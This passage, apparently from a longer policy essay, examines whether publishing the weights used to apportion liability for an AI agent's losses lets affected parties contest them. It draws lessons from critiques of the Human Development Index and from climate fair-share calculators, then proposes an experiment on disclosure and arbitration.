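| Information about the entries and how investigators chose them | Only the weights |
| Reasons that a reviewer would accept | Something to criticise, but no standard for judging it |
| An impartial forum | Nothing |
| Power to change the shares | Nothing |

Hu and colleagues leave most of these choices to whoever governs the field in which the agent works. The documents they want before deployment are for parties further down the chain. The customer is outside that chain, so it might not see the weights until after it had lost its records.

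*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes between information that is enough to start a review of a decision and information that is enough to overturn it. The deployer's critics could start a review by showing that a slightly different weight would reverse the order of the two companies. To overturn the decision, they would have to show that the different weight is better, and people with different values may disagree about what would show that.

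Much of the research on contesting AI decisions concerns mistakes about individuals. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision, because a person thinks it is wrong, from seeking recourse, when they accept it as correct but still want to reverse it. A rejected borrower might contest an error in her credit record, or seek recourse by paying off a debt. Objecting to a weight differs from both because it challenges the rule itself, which the investigators may have applied perfectly.

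The best evidence on what makes challenges succeed is more about entries than weights. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about automated decisions, of which 120 had ended. Challengers won 101 of the 109 cases (93 per cent) in which they obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. In one successful case, US regulators won a $365,000 settlement after the pattern of results showed that a company's hiring software filtered out applicants over 55.

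These figures don't show that access to evidence causes success, and Stewart doesn't claim that they do. People with strong cases may find it easier to get evidence. The coding rules make this problem worse. In borderline cases, a challenger who could make a specific, testable claim about the system counted as having partial access. One researcher did all the coding, and "winning" included settlements of $50,000 or more.

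In six cases in the collection, however, challengers examined online platforms' algorithms in full and still lost, because a US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from many kinds of liability. The legal point doesn't depend on the small number of cases. If a contract or statute made the published weights final, perfect information about them would not help the tool maker challenge them.

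*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) asks for accessible ways to challenge important decisions and for review by a forum that people recognise as impartial. It also warns that organisations can earn deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice. A developer could publish its weights, invite comments and never change them. The weights would be visible, but they might be even harder to challenge, because the developer could cite the consultation in court.

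Fixing the weights early also conflicts with keeping them open to challenge. If the tool maker could overturn them after the loss, no company could have relied on them when deciding how much to spend on testing. If new weights applied only to later accidents, the tool maker could win its argument and still pay its share under the old weights. A reasonable compromise would let parties challenge the entries after an accident but the weights only at fixed intervals, with an exception for outsiders who had no say in the original choice.

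The customer may not want to challenge the weights, since the four parties together owe it 900,000 dollars under either set. It has a financial reason to object only if the weights affect the residual or if one of the parties can't pay.

### Three decades of the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index since 1990 and gives health, education and income equal weight. Because the formula and its weights are public, outsiders can recalculate the results.

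Some of their objections led to changes. Early versions scored each country against the lowest and highest values observed among all countries, so a country's index could fall even if the country improved in every respect. Critics pointed this out in 1992, and UNDP adopted constant limits for the scales in 1994, as McGillivray and Noorbakhsh recount.

Critics also objected that the index added its three parts, so a high score on one could fully make up for a low score on another. This objection took much longer to have an effect, and UNDP only began multiplying the parts in 2010. That year, *Review of HDI Critiques and Potential Improvements* (Kovacevic, 2010) covered 20 years of criticism and proposed changes. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) complained that critics had raised the problem from the outset and that the solution had created new ones.

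One of the new problems was hard to see from the equal weights. Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if people lived a year less. Under the 2010 formula, this price is approximately

I × ln(I / I₀) / (L − L₀),

where I is income per person, L is life expectancy, and I₀ and L₀ are the lowest values on the two scales. If a country's income is barely above the minimum, the logarithm is close to 0, and so is the price. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated a price of 51 cents in Zimbabwe and about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries. According to the index, Zimbabwe would therefore have made progress if a policy had raised yearly income by 52 cents per person and shortened the average life by a year.

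Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, expected most users not to realise that the index's new formula had greatly reduced the weight on long life in poor countries compared with rich ones. He said UNDP's reports had never explicitly discussed the index's trade-offs. So a value choice in a published formula can remain practically invisible until someone with the right training does the calculation.

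UNDP also denied that the trade-offs expressed values. Two other economists had drawn on Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, answered for UNDP that the index measures people's capabilities and that it was "incorrect" to read the numbers as values. The change had lowered Africa's average from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's, which Rodríguez thought hardly mattered. Ravallion replied that it was inconsistent to dismiss the trade-offs as irrelevant while defending the new formula for how it limited them. UNDP had no obvious answer to this, because deciding how far income can make up for an early death is a value choice. The index had been published for 20 years, and the two sides still disagreed about whether its formula expressed values at all.

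Most of these critics were economists. For *How do we measure wellbeing?* (Sud, 2025), the International Science Council sent questions about the index to around 50 experts and received 17 replies. Experts without a background in statistics were reluctant to take part, partly because the subject was so technical. People who have lost records because of an AI agent are unlikely to find a table of weights more inviting.

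Critics had complained that the index ignored human rights, and one remarked that a long-lived prisoner with access to a library would score well. In 1991, UNDP published a separate Human Freedom Index that ranked 88 countries on 40 indicators, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Development Report Says Freedom Needed to Spur Economic Progress*. Governments with very bad scores protested and got results faster. The next year's report contained only a watered-down version with general regional trends, as Moorehead (1992) reported in *Keeping score in the world of human rights abuses*. The governments had successfully challenged a published score, but the change made the judgements about individual countries less visible.

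It is less clear whether the Human Development Index has changed what governments do. None of the experts in Sud's consultation could give an example of its use in policy advocacy or decisions beyond reports and other communication. However, members of the project's steering group recalled changes in the index that led to high-level meetings, and Ravallion notes that UNDP itself has documented many examples of influence. No one owes a fixed sum because of a country's score, though. More people would probably examine weights that decided who paid 1 million dollars, but the companies would also try harder to influence those weights.

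### Fair shares of climate action

Like companies in a deployment chain, countries negotiating over climate change have to divide a burden. They can base each country's share on its past emissions, its wealth or other grounds. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, call this an "irreducibly normative" question, but find that some influential studies claim to answer it without making value judgements.

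A technical step can contain a value judgement, as in the Climate Action Tracker, a widely used rating of countries' climate efforts. Its method drops studies whose results are statistical outliers, but a study can be an outlier just because few researchers share its view of fairness. According to *Bias Found in Prominent “Fair Share” Assessments of Global Climate Action*, dropping these studies removes whole categories of ethical positions and favours the biggest historical polluters.

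The Stockholm Environment Institute, which made this criticism, helped build a rival tool, the *Climate Equity Reference Calculator*. Its users choose how much past emissions count compared with a country's capacity to pay, how progressive the burden should be, and the year from which to count emissions. The Climate Equity Reference Project's *About the Climate Equity Reference Calculator* explains that the chosen values apply to all countries, so users can't set one standard for their own country and another for its rivals.

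Revealing the starting year is especially useful because counting from 1850 instead of 1990 generally increases the share assigned to countries that industrialised early, even if the weight on past emissions stays the same. A similar calculator for AI agents would let users change the entries and the formula as well as the weights.

Disclosure seems to have helped more people object here than it did with the Human Development Index. Campaigners don't need to build their own model, and Climate Action Network (2022), an international network of environmental groups, describes how its members have used the framework. Before the 2015 Paris summit, civil society organisations agreed on a range of settings through deliberation, and researchers used that range to assess countries' pledges. But each country still sets its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, so the calculator can support a challenge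 to a pledge, but no one can enforce the result.

### Numbers more exact than the evidence

The judgements behind a share of 0.36 are much less precise than the figure. If every entry could reasonably be 0.1 higher or lower, the developer's share could be anything from 0.26 to 0.46 and the deployer's anything from 0.20 to 0.40. These ranges overlap, so the investigators could not say which company should pay more. The audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* similarly found that the positions of a few countries, particularly in the middle of the ranking, depended on the weights and on how the scores were combined.

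Investigators could respond by publishing ranges of weights. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Multi-Criteria Mapping, in which each participant weights the criteria and gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each one. The organisers show the results separately for each group, such as business owners and residents. A wide range of weights shows that people disagree about how much a criterion matters. The method takes a lot of work and is hard to repeat across countries, so it would be better suited to investigating a 1 million dollar loss than an unwanted purchase of eggs.

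Ranges would also show which disagreements affect the outcome most. In the earlier example, the developer wanted Standards to weigh 0.3 and the deployer wanted 0.5. Between those weights, the developer's share varies from 0.24 to 0.32, a difference of 80,000 dollars. An uncertainty of 0.1 either way in the entries makes a difference of 200,000 dollars, so the companies would do better to argue about the entries first.

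Someone still has to choose a single figure, because the customer can't collect a range. But a jury's percentages look just as exact as that figure.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people will reject any exchange rate between the dimensions. They may think a company that hid a danger from its users can't make up for it by following industry standards, however closely. Philosophers call values incommensurable if no common scale can measure them. A weighted sum puts everything on one scale, so publishing its weights can't satisfy someone who objects to using a single scale.

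Higher entries don't solve the problem. If the investigators raised the deployer's entry on Regulation from 0.6 to the maximum of 1, the deployer's share under the first set of weights would rise only from 0.30 to 0.38. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues explain that a limit must be built into how the scores are combined, or good scores elsewhere can offset it. The parties could adopt a separate rule, such as requiring a company that deliberately hid a known danger to pay at least half of the damages. They could publish this rule next to the weights and argue about it in the same way.

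Investigators could also publish the scores on each dimension without combining them. In 2026, the UN's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP chose a set of separate indicators rather than a single index. This suits a report on national wellbeing, but a court has to turn its findings into a sum of money. A court with only the separate scores would still have to weigh them, perhaps without explaining how.

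The dispute may matter less than it seems for parties whose scores are similar across dimensions. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues applied 17 methods to invented data for ten countries, and most gave similar rankings. The rankings differed mainly for countries with very uneven scores and for methods that took their weights from the data. In the database case, the deployer scored much worse on Regulation than on any other dimension, so the choice of method greatly affects its result.

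### Weights chosen for their result

Once the entries are public, anyone can work backwards from the result they want to the weights that produce it. For example, if Practice weighs 0.2, a weight of 0.45 on Standards gives the developer exactly 30 per cent. Someone who had already decided on 30 per cent could then invent a principle that required 0.45.

Some indices openly let each country use the weights that make it look best, a method called benefit of the doubt. If each party in the database case could do this, the developer and the tool maker would put all the weight on Regulation and owe 100,000 dollars each. The deployer would put all of it on Standards and owe 200,000, and the user would owe nothing. The customer would recover only 400,000 dollars. If every weight had to be at least 0.2, the customer would recover 700,000.

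Fixing one set of weights in advance prevents this, but investigators can still adjust the scores to get the result they want. If they know that Standards weighs 0.6, they can lower the developer's share to 30 per cent by entering a score of 0.4 instead of 0.5. The experiments with mock jurors suggest that they may do this without noticing. A better safeguard would be for one group to set the weights before the accident and another to score the parties without knowing the weights.

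### Parties with experts

Published weights are most useful to people who can analyse them. The developer saves 4,000 dollars when one percentage point of weight moves to Regulation. If it faces 200 similar disputes a year, it would save 800,000 dollars, enough to pay several economists to analyse the weights, while the volunteer tool maker may face one dispute in a lifetime.

But secrecy would hardly help the volunteer, because the developer would still have the best lawyers and know the most about its model. A free calculator and an adviser paid from a common fund would reduce that advantage. The adviser matters more, since the volunteer can use the calculator to see how a different entry would change the result, but not to tell whether the evidence supports that entry.

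### A test for AI agents

The monitoring experiments that Hu and colleagues report did not test whether people can find value choices in a table or successfully challenge them. Researchers could test this with a version of the database case.

Participants would include people who build, deploy and use agents, and owners of small businesses with records to lose. Each would read the same evidence and a proposed division of responsibility that the researchers had deliberately tilted towards one company. The tilt would be in the weights for some participants, in the Standards entries for others, and in a breach counted twice for the rest. The researchers would also randomly assign each participant one of four forms of disclosure:

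- only the shares;
- the shares with written reasons but no weights;
- the shares with the weights;
- the shares with the weights, entries, scoring guide and a calculator.

Participants would then say what, if anything, was unfair about the division. Publishing the weights makes value choices visible if it helps people find the tilt more often than written reasons do. If it helps only when the tilt is in the weights, and makes people less likely to notice a tilt in the entries, publishing the weights alone is a distraction. The researchers would need about 160 people in each group, or about 1,900 across the 12 combinations of tilt and disclosure, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase from 30 to 45 per cent in the proportion who find the tilt.

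A second stage would test whether the choices are contestable. Participants could send their objections to experienced arbitrators, who would not know which divisions contained a tilt. Some divisions would contain none, to check whether the arbitrators corrected real faults or just rewarded persuasive writing. Each participant's payment would depend on the final shares, which would give participants a reason to exaggerate, as real companies have. In some groups the arbitrators could change the shares, and in others they could only publish a comment.

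The researchers would count who objected, whose objections succeeded and whether the changes removed the tilt. They would also give half of the business owners an independent adviser. If owners changed the result only when they had an adviser, a regulator that required companies to publish their weights would also have to pay for advice.
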